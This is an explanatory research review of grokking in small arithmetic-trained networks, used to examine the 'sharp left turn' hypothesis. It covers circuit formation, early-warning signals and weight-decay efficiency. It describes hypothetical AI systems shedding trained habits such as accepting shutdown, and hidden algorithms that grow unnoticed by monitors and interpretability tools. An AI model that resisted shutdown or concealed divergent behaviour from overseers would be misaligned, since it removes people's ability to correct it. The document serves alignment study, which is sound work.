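# Grokking as a laboratory model of sudden capability gain in AI alignment research

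## Grokking, the sharp left turn and the proposed experiment

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears in neural network training. The network first memorizes its training examples and fails on everything else. Much later, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it learns to solve the whole task. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the pattern in small networks learning arithmetic.

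The sharp left turn is a hypothesis from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The hypothesis is that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalize to many new domains, but its alignment will not. Nobody can safely test this by waiting for it to happen, but a researcher can repeat a grokking run at will on a single graphics processor.

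The proposed experiment uses grokking to study the sharp left turn. A researcher would train a small network to follow an extra rule, let it grok, and check whether it still follows the rule. How useful the result would be depends on how closely grokking resembles the sharp left turn.

### Training a network to add

The example throughout is addition modulo a number p, such as 97. The sum of two numbers modulo 97 is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by 97, so 50 + 60 = 110 becomes 13. This works like a clock with 97 hours instead of 12. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) also compares modular arithmetic to a clock.

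There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs. The researcher picks some at random as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set (Power and colleagues call it the validation set). The share used for training is called the data fraction. The network never trains on the test pairs, so its accuracy on them shows whether it has learned the rule or only memorized the training answers.

The network itself is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each pair it produces 97 scores, called logits, one for every possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

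probability of answer c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_96))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 97 possible answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57, and picks the right answer about 1% of the time, which is chance level. A network that is certain and right has a loss of zero. Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss on some training pairs, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

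Weight decay adds a second pressure, which shrinks all parameters at each step whether or not that helps with the examples. With w for a parameter, u for the change computed from the loss, η for the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ for the strength of the decay, the update is

w ← w − η(u + λw)

In most of their runs, Power and colleagues set η to 0.001 and λ to 1. Weight decay then shrinks every parameter by 0.1% per step, so a parameter halves in about 700 steps unless it keeps helping to reduce the training loss.

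The network was a two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind used in large language models. It had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols, which is more than enough to memorize a few thousand answers. A network that memorizes its training set does well on that set but fails on the test set. This is called overfitting, and engineers normally stop training when it happens.

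### What the 2022 curves showed

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers, and they left some runs going for days instead of the hours they had intended, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). Alethea Power told a conference that a team member had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training, according to Quanta Magazine. When the team looked again, the network was correctly solving sums it had not seen in training. They named this "grokking", after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for total understanding.

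Power and colleagues built tables for about a dozen operations, including modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. It had to infer how the symbols relate from the filled-in entries alone, much as a person solves a Sudoku.

Their best-known curves come from a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached perfection near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose between step 100 and roughly step 100,000, which means the network was assigning more probability to wrong answers during that period.

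Power and colleagues did that run without weight decay, to show how late generalization can start. Weight decay is therefore not strictly necessary for grokking, though it helps a great deal. In their comparison on permutations, it more than halved the amount of data needed, relative to most other adjustments. The rise in test accuracy looks sudden on a logarithmic scale of training steps, but it may be more gradual on a linear one. It falls somewhere between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, so it could have taken up most of the run.

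The delay also depends heavily on the data. For permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%. Five such cuts would multiply it by five to eight. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise roughly together, and there is little or no grokking. For one of the more complicated polynomials, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

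The successful networks showed visible traces of what they had learned. One network was trained on modular addition, and its training did not explicitly include the fact that the numbers wrap around. When the team projected its output weights onto a flat plot, the numbers lay around a circle, in an order that matched repeated addition of 8.

### Soares's argument

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, published the essay that made the sharp left turn a standard topic. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. In his view, it would not need to practice its most dangerous feats, just as humans reached the moon even though they did not evolve to build rockets.

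Soares argues that capabilities spread like this because they form an "attractor well", meaning that AIs with very different starting points tend to converge on them. Many different training tasks reward the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, just as arithmetic underlies many separate facts about apples in bags. But the well doesn't determine what the AI is optimizing for, since good planning serves almost any goal. Soares sees no similar well that would pull an AI toward the goal its developers had in mind.

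That alone would not explain why alignment training that had been working should stop working, so Soares adds that the training was shallow. It produced habits that gave the right behaviour in the situations it covered. In his account, an AI that reasons well about consequences will find that some of these habits, such as letting people switch it off, get in the way of its goals. He expects the AI to lose those habits much as people stop making mistakes in arithmetic once they learn it.

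He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to let designated characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Its training against wishful thinking carries over to new situations, because clear thinking is part of general capability, but its training to accept shutdown does not.

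His central analogy is evolution. Natural selection shaped apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on their genes, directly or through relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their environment this behavior served fitness well enough. Humans later became able to reason about fitness explicitly, but they did not adopt it as their goal. They continued to enjoy good food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

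This is one historical case, and it is disputed. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. Soares himself describes the core of his essay as more a summary of his position than an argument for it. But he does propose a mechanism, and researchers could look for parts of it in a smaller system.

### Five claims, and the link to grokking

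The essay bundles together predictions that could be true or false separately. Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, pulled them apart (Vika is the forum name of the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna):

- Claim 1: an AI's capabilities will generalize far, to many domains for which nobody trained it.
- Claim 1a: capabilities in all of these domains will generalize at the same time.
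- Claim 1b: the change will come as a discrete transition instead of a continuous improvement.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: humans will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem fast enough.

Claims 1a and 1b make the scenario worse, but it can happen without them. For 1b, Vika and colleagues suggest that an AI might improve steadily at many skills that all depend on one missing piece, such as an understanding of its own place in the world. Once the AI gains that piece, the other skills would suddenly become far more useful.

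A review comment posted under Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, uses grokking to describe one way a network might become a coherent agent. In the comment's hypothetical, a network learns by trial and reward, and starts out as a fuzzy collection of rules of thumb that together more or less pursue some goals. Training favours whatever performs better, and a coherent agent performs better than the fuzzy collection. The more agent-like parts could slowly take over, or, in a process "more akin to grokking", the network could switch from the fuzzy collection to a coherent agent that training had already been moving towards.

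On either path, the worry is that the coherent agent may not inherit the fuzzy collection's goals, because it stores goals in a different way. Training pushes toward an agent that scores well, but it doesn't favour one with the old goals over another that scores at least as well. The commenter acknowledges that this is an intuition and that they have not worked on the problem.

The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* draws a more worrying conclusion from grokking. In the arithmetic networks, the general solution starts to form near the beginning of training, while memorized answers still determine nearly all of the output. If large models work the same way, a capable algorithm could be forming while a well-behaved one still determines the output, and the capable algorithm might never have had any alignment properties to lose. Replies to the post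 dispute its claims about geometry. The post also expresses doubt that the finding transfers to large language models, because the arithmetic networks have far more parameters than their task requires and large language models do not.

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* also makes this link. The post discusses methods for detecting sudden shifts during training, motivated by the belief that most of the risk lies in abrupt, unwanted changes to a model's values or capabilities, which it equates with sharp left turns.

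### The experiment in outline

The constraint in the experiment is a required output behaviour that stands in for an alignment property. As an illustration, suppose the network must answer 0 whenever the first number is 5, whatever the true sum. The experiment has four steps.

1. Train a small network on modular addition together with the constraint.
2. Continue while the network memorizes. Training accuracy is near perfect, test accuracy is near chance, and the researcher confirms that the network obeys the constraint.
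3. Keep training until the general solution forms and test accuracy climbs.
4. Test the constraint again, including on pairs that were never in the training set.

The experiment would track compliance, which is how often the network obeys the constraint on the inputs it covers. If compliance collapses as test accuracy rises, the result resembles what claim 2 describes. Comparison runs would have to show that the transition, and not longer training alone, caused the collapse.

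The outcome is hard to predict. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to some training pairs with answers from other pairs, and found that up to 1,000 of these errors had little effect on whether the network generalized. Every run also reached 100% training accuracy "at some point", wrong answers included, so the network can store exceptions. But that wording doesn't establish whether it kept them after generalizing. In a similar test, according to Quanta Magazine, a University of Maryland team found that once their network had grokked, it gave correct answers even where its training data were wrong. A constraint, unlike scattered errors, has a pattern, so a network might learn "5 means 0" as a separate small rule.

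Whether any of this bears on Soares's scenario depends on four features. Abruptness is the most obvious, but it is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because the climb in the 2022 curves may have lasted a long time and claim 1b is optional anyway.

Hidden preparation is a more promising parallel. In grokking, the network memorizes answers, forms the general circuit and removes the memorized answers in overlapping stages while the test curve stays flat, so a researcher can ask at which stage a constraint is lost. Soares's story also has a period in which everything looks fine from outside.

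Grokking's dependence on training settings counts against the analogy. A researcher can lengthen, shorten or eliminate the delay by changing the amount of data, whereas Soares expects intelligent systems in general to make the turn if developers push them far enough. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* reports speculation by the interpretability researchers Nanda and Lieberum that grokking happens constantly in large models and that smooth loss curves are many small jumps added together. If they are right, the laboratory settings only isolate a common event, which weakens this objection. But each event would also be small, which fits poorly with a single decisive turn.

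Grokking and the sharp left turn differ most in breadth. A network that groks modular addition goes from answering about half of a 9,409-entry table correctly to answering all of it, while the AI in Soares's example goes from playing video games to reshaping the world.

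## What changes inside the network before test accuracy jumps

A flat test curve shows that the network still gets unseen sums wrong, but not whether anything useful is forming inside it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated this by first working out how a small network that had grokked addition modulo 113 computes its answers, then searching earlier stages of its training for the same computation.

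The team trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs. Each training step used the whole training set, so one epoch (a full pass through the set) was one step.

### Addition by rotation

The comparison between modular arithmetic and a clock is almost literal here. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The number a gets the angle wa, where

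w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number called the frequency (2π is a full turn, or 360 degrees). Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle exactly k times and ends where it began, so the wrap-around takes care of itself.

The network works with sines and cosines of these angles:

1. The embedding, a learned table that turns each input symbol into a list of values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
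2. The middle of the network multiplies and combines them, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The total is the logit for c.

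A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For every frequency, this happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer.

Take 60 + 61 = 121, which leaves 8 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each unit is worth about 44.6 degrees. After dropping full turns, 60 sits at 156.1 degrees and 61 at 200.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.914 and −0.935, and their sines are 0.405 and −0.354. The first identity gives

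cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.914)(−0.935) − (0.405)(−0.354) = 0.998

which is the cosine of 356.8 degrees, the sum of the two angles. The number 8 also sits at 356.8 degrees, so candidate 8 scores 1. But candidate 0 is only 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is nearly a tie.

That is why the network needs several frequencies. This one used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (Other runs settle on different ones.) Wrong answers that come close at one frequency tend to do badly at another:

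| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 105 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The table weights all five frequencies equally. The real network scales them by somewhat different amounts, all large, so a gap like this becomes near certainty once the logits turn into probabilities.

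Nanda and colleagues have unusually strong evidence for their account of what the trained network is doing. They tested it by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the computation was slightly harmful. A weighted sum of the five cosines also accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

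### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

Once the team knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much of the rotation algorithm was already present in any saved version of the network. They did this by writing the logits as a sum of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier transform) and editing that sum.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those that carry the algorithm at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do using only the rotation algorithm. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do without the algorithm. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so deleting a few should barely affect a network that has only memorized.

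These two measures divide the run into three phases.

During memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400), training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. The network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies.

**Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and test loss both stay flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network keeps giving the right answers to its training pairs while changing how it computes them. The sum of its squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay drives the change.

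During cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000), test loss drops suddenly and the squared weights fall sharply. The network loses the memorizing circuit, whose output had outweighed the right answers on unseen pairs.

So the generalizing circuit forms well before test loss falls. The jump itself comes mostly from removing what was in its way.

This complicates the proposed experiment's compliance check, which takes place before test accuracy climbs. At epoch 1,500, the check would examine a network that relies on memorized answers. At epoch 9,000, the training and test curves would look much as they did at epoch 1,500, but the network would already depend heavily on the rotation circuit. A researcher should therefore check compliance at both points. These epoch numbers don't carry over to other runs. In all five runs with this design, memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the later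 phases came at different times.

### How abrupt the jump is

Test accuracy climbs during cleanup, so the climb took at most about 4,600 epochs. That is a third of the training up to the end of cleanup and 11.5% of the whole run. The climb was fast compared with the wait before it, but not instantaneous.

It looks much faster on a logarithmic time axis, which gives the same width to each factor of ten and so squeezes late events together. The following shares are simple arithmetic on the phase boundaries, for an axis that runs from epoch 1 to epoch 40,000:

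| Phase | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 3.5% | 68% |
| Circuit formation | 20% | 18% |
| Cleanup | 11.5% | 4% |
| After cleanup | 65% | 10% |

On a logarithmic axis, the cleanup phase takes up only a third of the width it has on a linear axis, so it starts to look like a sudden jump. The effect is even stronger in the best-known curves, from 2022. The climb in test accuracy could take up as much as 90% of the run there, but it gets only a sixth of the logarithmic axis, which starts at step 1.

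Some of the jump's sharpness comes from the accuracy metric, which records only whether the right answer has the highest logit. Accuracy doesn't change if the right answer moves up from fiftieth place to second. But the metric can't be the whole explanation. Test loss, which is continuous, also stayed flat during circuit formation because the memorizing circuit was still producing confident wrong answers on unseen pairs. Restricted loss moves earlier because it removes those wrong answers.

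The network changes faster at the jump, whichever measure is used. Restricted loss bends visibly there, and the weights shrink faster than before. The run looks like a slow build-up followed by a quicker switch from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

### Tests for a true phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Physicists can test whether a change is a true phase transition by checking whether it gets sharper as the system gets larger, because a crossover stays rounded at any size. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition. They used the data fraction in place of temperature and the prime p as the system size, since a larger p gives a larger version of the same task.

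They also needed a measure of how ordered the network is inside. They recorded its internal activity on held-out pairs and computed

m = log(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others)

A high m means a few patterns dominate the activity, as expected in a network that uses a handful of frequencies. The team trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 data fractions, then repeated the analysis on a finer grid with primes up to 397.

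As p grew, the change from low m to high m became steeper. The next check used the Binder cumulant, a quantity that physicists use to locate transitions:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for an average over the 50 networks. If there is a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed near a data fraction of 0.39 on the first grid and 0.42 on the finer one.

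Bi and colleagues also measured how much m varied between networks with identical settings. This variation peaks near the boundary. In a crossover, the peak should stop growing once p is large enough, but a formula with unlimited growth fitted the data better than one that levels off. The difference was 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, which counts as strong support for unlimited growth. However, they tested only one simple formula that levels off, and the finer grid contained only six primes.

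They could not determine what kind of transition it is. In some transitions, such as boiling, two distinct states coexist at the boundary. Negative values of U at the largest primes suggest this kind, but it should also have split the networks into two groups by their value of m, and they formed only one.

For the sharp left turn, the main limitation is that Bi and colleagues measured each network at the end of training. Their result is good evidence of a sharp boundary in the amount of data, but Claim 1b, that capabilities arrive in a discrete transition, is about sharpness in time. A small increase in data could change the final outcome from failure to success even if accuracy rises slowly in every successful network.

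*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) tracks a quantity, D, over time. Wang feeds the gradient, the list of slopes used to adjust each parameter during training, into a model of spreading cascades borrowed from earthquake research. The largest cascade grows roughly as N to the power D, where N is the number of parameters. D was about 0.90 before the jump in test accuracy and about 1.20 afterwards. Random gradients give a D of about 1.

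The task, however, was XOR, a logical function with only four possible inputs, and Wang trained on all four. With no unseen inputs, the runs could not show delayed generalization. Wang cites a companion study that reports the same crossing for addition modulo 59, so the claim about grokking depends on that study. Even in the XOR runs, D rose continuously.

### Slow representations and a fast readout

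Restricted and excluded loss apply only to networks that add by rotation. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden progress without assuming any particular algorithm. They split each network into two parts. The readout is the final layer, which turns internal activity into logits. Everything before it produces the network's representation of the input.

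They judged the representation by projecting it at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and finding the smallest number at which a linear rule could still separate the different answers at least half the time. They call this number the critical dimension, and a lower value means a better organized representation.

The experiments used fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, the composition of permutations, and a task in which 3 of 40 inputs determine the answer. In every combination tested, the critical dimension fell substantially before test accuracy started to rise. Roughly 20–80% of the total fall came before that point on training examples, and 5–50% on test examples.

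The readout changed faster. Between the end of memorization and the start of the jump in test accuracy, the representation biased the readout toward fitting training examples much more than unseen ones. This bias faded as the network grokked and was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok.

Chou and colleagues present this as a correction to an earlier account, in which the representation barely changes until grokking begins. Their result agrees with the findings from the rotation circuit but comes from a different method, which makes hidden preparation more credible as a general feature of grokking. But where the test figure is only 5%, nearly all of the improvement on unseen examples came during the jump or after it.

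A delayed jump in test accuracy doesn't always follow hidden progress. The team re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits, in which the researchers had enlarged the starting weights and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. In that case, the representation got worse before the jump. Nanda and colleagues also found that a network trained without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss never rose. Its test curve was flat because no generalizing circuit was forming.

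### Measures built with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies in the trained network, then used them to analyze earlier stages of training. They mention a variant that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss. With this variant, researchers don't need to know in advance which frequencies the network will use, but they must still know that it will use frequencies. They acknowledge that their measures are specific to this task and cannot predict when test accuracy will jump.

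In the laboratory this is a minor inconvenience, because a researcher can train the network to the end, work out its algorithm and then return to the versions saved during training. Developers worried about a sharp left turn could not do that, because they would need a warning before anyone had seen the system's final algorithm.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) tests a signal that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. The signal comes from the curvature of the loss landscape, where each setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is its height. On flat ground, walking east and then north leads to the same place as walking north and then east, but on a curved surface the two routes can end in different places.

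Xu applies the same idea to training steps. Starting from the same parameters, take a step on one batch of examples, A, and then on another, B. Then start again and take the steps in the opposite order. The "commutator defect" measures how far apart the two end points are:

defect = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|)

Here θ_AB denotes the parameters after training on batch A and then batch B, θ_BA denotes the parameters after training in the reverse order, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, η is the step size, and vertical bars denote length.

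Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, four of which grokked. The warning occurs when the defect exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum. In all 12 grokking runs at the standard learning rate, the warning came 600–1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps. These runs took about 1,900–3,400 steps to grok.

Lower learning rates gave longer warnings. At the lowest rate, the warning came about 128,000 steps before the jump, a lead of 95% of the time to grokking. At a rate 100 times higher, the lead was only 24% of the time to grokking, and the warning more or less coincided with the jump.

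Even a 95% lead seems to provide little information about when test accuracy will jump. By Xu's figures, the warning came at around step 1,600 at the standard rate and 8,000 at the lowest rate, while the jump moved from about step 2,700 to about step 136,000. The signal seems to mark an early stage of training.

The defect also produces false alarms. In the two operations that never grokked, it still rose to 30–50 times its early level, compared with at least 513 times in the runs that did grok. The two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards, but their curves overlap early in training, so someone watching a new system would not know which kind of curve they had.

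### What happens when the signal is forced or suppressed

Xu also intervened in training to test whether the curvature plays a causal role. In one set of experiments, Xu identified the directions in which the attention weights mostly move during training, then weakened the part of the gradient outside those directions from step 500 onward. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600–800 steps. Removing it completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

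The complete removal proves little, because restricting training to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. In the partial version, using random directions changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that the effect is specific to the main path. Sixteen random directions out of about 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening the rest amounts to shrinking the whole gradient, which Xu's training method, AdamW, would largely undo by rescaling. The experiment suggests that grokking needs movement outside the main path, but the random control doesn't establish how special that path is.

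In the other experiments, Xu pushed the parameters along the directions in which the two orders of training disagreed, by 50 to 500 times the size of a normal gradient step. If curvature triggered grokking, this should have made it happen earlier, but all 27 runs generalized at about the usual time, near step 3,200. The defect is better understood as a sign that the network is reorganizing than as the cause.

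### A second algorithm beneath the first

The post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* generalizes from the rotation circuit to argue against a common picture of the loss landscape, in which each basin belongs to one algorithm. In that picture, a network that groks sits at the bottom of the memorization basin until it happens to find a path to the general solution.

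The post argues that the network moves toward the memorizing and general solutions at the same time. Most of each training step improves memorization, but a small part improves the general circuit. In a space with so many dimensions, the two kinds of progress need not interfere much. Someone watching the loss sees the network descend into the memorization basin, because nearly all the visible improvement comes from memorization.

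If training in general works like this, it undermines one plan for alignment, which is to shape the loss landscape so that a well-behaved algorithm has a very wide basin. A hidden algorithm with a lower loss could grow even in that basin, and researchers using interpretability tools might mistake its early stages for noise.

According to the post, the general circuit dates from almost the start of training, but the network did not use the key frequencies during the first 1,400 epochs. Chou and colleagues' results partly support the post, because the representation in their permutation example was already improving during memorization. But their measure cannot show whether that improvement was part of the final algorithm.

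One commenter objects by citing research on mode connectivity, which is whether two trained networks can be joined by a path along which the loss stays low. The cited evidence suggests that in realistic settings, networks share a basin only if they generalize in similar ways. Others reply that this evidence mainly concerns straight paths, and that there is no reason to expect training to follow one.

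Another commenter objects to the word "basin". On their strict definition, all points in a basin implement exactly the same algorithm, down to the intermediate steps. Each new piece of circuitry then moves the network into a different basin, so it passes through dozens of them before it groks and is never in two at once. This may well be the better description of the geometry, but the alignment worry remains under either definition, because a circuit still grew for thousands of epochs without affecting test accuracy.

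The rotation circuit also gives correct answers on the training pairs, so training could make the network rely on it more without losing accuracy. Training would not strengthen a hidden algorithm that gave different outputs on the training examples, but it could strengthen one that matched the visible algorithm throughout training and differed only on other inputs, which is the case Soares worries about.

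## Why weight decay favours the general solution over memorization

The memorizing circuit and the rotation circuit, which generalizes, give the same answers on the training pairs. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that further training replaces the memorizing circuit with the generalizing one because the generalizing circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters, and weight decay penalizes large parameters.

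### Logits per unit of norm

The theory starts from the total loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · P²

Cross-entropy is the training loss used so far. The second term is weight decay written as a penalty. P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the decay, much as λ did in the earlier update rule.

Once training accuracy is perfect, multiplying all the logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy, because it makes the network more confident in answers that are already right. But larger logits usually require larger parameters, which raise the weight decay penalty. Training settles where these two effects balance.

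Suppose the network contains two circuits that both answer the training pairs correctly. In this invented example, the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 40 to give the right answers a logit of 10, and the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 20. For the same cross-entropy, the memorizing circuit's penalty is four times as large. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even though training accuracy can't improve.

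Varma and colleagues call this property efficiency, which is roughly the size of the logits a circuit produces per unit of parameter norm. This ratio changes as a circuit grows stronger, so for the formal definition they scale all circuits to the same average logit. The circuit with the lowest norm is then the most efficient.

They explain grokking with three ingredients:

1. The task has a generalizing circuit as well as a memorizing one.
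2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

Efficiency explains why the network eventually switches. Slow learning explains why it memorizes first.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, the team built a model so simple that they could change each one by hand. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. On training examples, both give the right answer a logit of 1. On test examples, the generalizing table still does so, but the memorizing table gives its logit of 1 to a wrong answer. Training only adjusts the strength of each table:

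logit = w_G × (generalizing table) + w_M × (memorizing table)

Each table's strength is the product of two adjustable factors. The first starts at zero, and gradient descent changes it in proportion to the size of the second, so the strength grows slowly if the second factor is tiny. Each table also has a norm, which is its weight decay penalty at a strength of 1.

| Run | Norm, generalizing | Norm, memorizing | Second factor, generalizing | Second factor, memorizing | Test loss |
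|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Falls late |
| Generalizing table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 1 | Stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Falls with training loss |

In the first run, the generalizing table barely grew until about step 2,500. It then displaced the memorizing table, and the total norm fell. The team did not simulate a task without a generalizing circuit, but the test loss would not fall in that case.

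The model also gives a formula for how far the switch goes. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. The team therefore set the norm of a table with strength w at w^(1/κ) · P, where P is its norm at a strength of 1. Since the tables agree on the training examples, moving strength from one to the other does not affect the cross-entropy, and the best split is the one with the smallest penalty. For κ below 2, this gives

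strength ∝ P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The generalizing table has half the norm of the memorizing table, so at the optimum it has eight times the strength. The memorizing table keeps some strength, but the generalizing table outweighs it. If κ is 2 or more, the lower-norm table has all the strength. The theory thus leaves open whether memorized answers vanish or only fade, which matters for any exceptions a network has stored.

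The team chose the norms and the learning speeds themselves, so the simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but not whether real networks have them.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why the generalizing circuit needs less weight norm than memorization by considering what happens when the training set gains one example. If the network already predicts the new answer, as a generalizing circuit would, its weights don't need to change and its norm stays the same. Fixing a wrong prediction requires extra norm.

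A generalizing circuit is always in the first position, so its cost doesn't depend on the number of training examples, D. A memorizing circuit is nearly always in the second, so its cost rises with D. For a handful of examples, storing the answers should be cheaper than building machinery for rotations. Somewhere above that, the two costs should cross:

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

When the training set is well above the critical dataset size, D_crit, the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one and the network should grok. Well below D_crit, memorizing is more efficient, so the network should keep memorizing. If a task has very few possible inputs, even a training set containing all of them may be too small to make the generalizing circuit more efficient.

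The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in this equation. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. In the formula for the two tables, α cancels out for the same reason. Weight decay has to be present for the difference in penalty to matter, but its strength should affect only how quickly the network reaches the end state.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and found a sharp boundary, near a weight decay of 1, between those that grokked and those that did not. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts where training ends up if it runs for long enough. In a sweep with a limited number of steps, a boundary in weight decay can appear simply because some networks are too slow to grok in time.

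### Measuring the cost of memorizing

To measure how much parameter norm memorization requires by itself, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with random answers. No rule connects random answers, so the network can only memorize them. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting parameters, then recorded the parameter norm and the logit of the correct answer. For a given logit, larger datasets required a larger norm, as predicted.

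The experiments on the generalizing circuit used large datasets with the true answers and included only networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the waves of the rotation algorithm. In these networks, the norm needed to produce a given logit did not depend on the dataset size.

The parameter norm that circuits needed varied a lot between runs. Some memorizing circuits needed less than some generalizing ones, and the team suspects that some rotation circuits need more than others because they use different frequencies. Measurements with random answers may also overstate the norm needed to memorize real sums. Because a + b equals b + a, a network memorizing real sums can store one answer for both orders, as the team mentions in a footnote, but it can't do this with random answers. If the norm is overstated, the true crossing point would be at a larger dataset, but it would still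 exist.

### Ungrokking

The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked will lose its ability to generalize if a researcher continues training it on a dataset smaller than D_crit. With that little data, memorizing requires a smaller weight norm than the general solution does, so weight decay favours memorizing. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking.

Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new material loses what it learned before, but it needs no new material. The researcher only removes examples, and the network already got all the remaining ones right. The theory also predicts that generalization should drop sharply around D_crit, and that this threshold does not depend on the strength of weight decay.

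The team trained networks on the full addition table until they reached perfect accuracy, then continued training them on subsets of various sizes. As the subsets got smaller, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The test accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The team repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and in most of them the drop again came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay.

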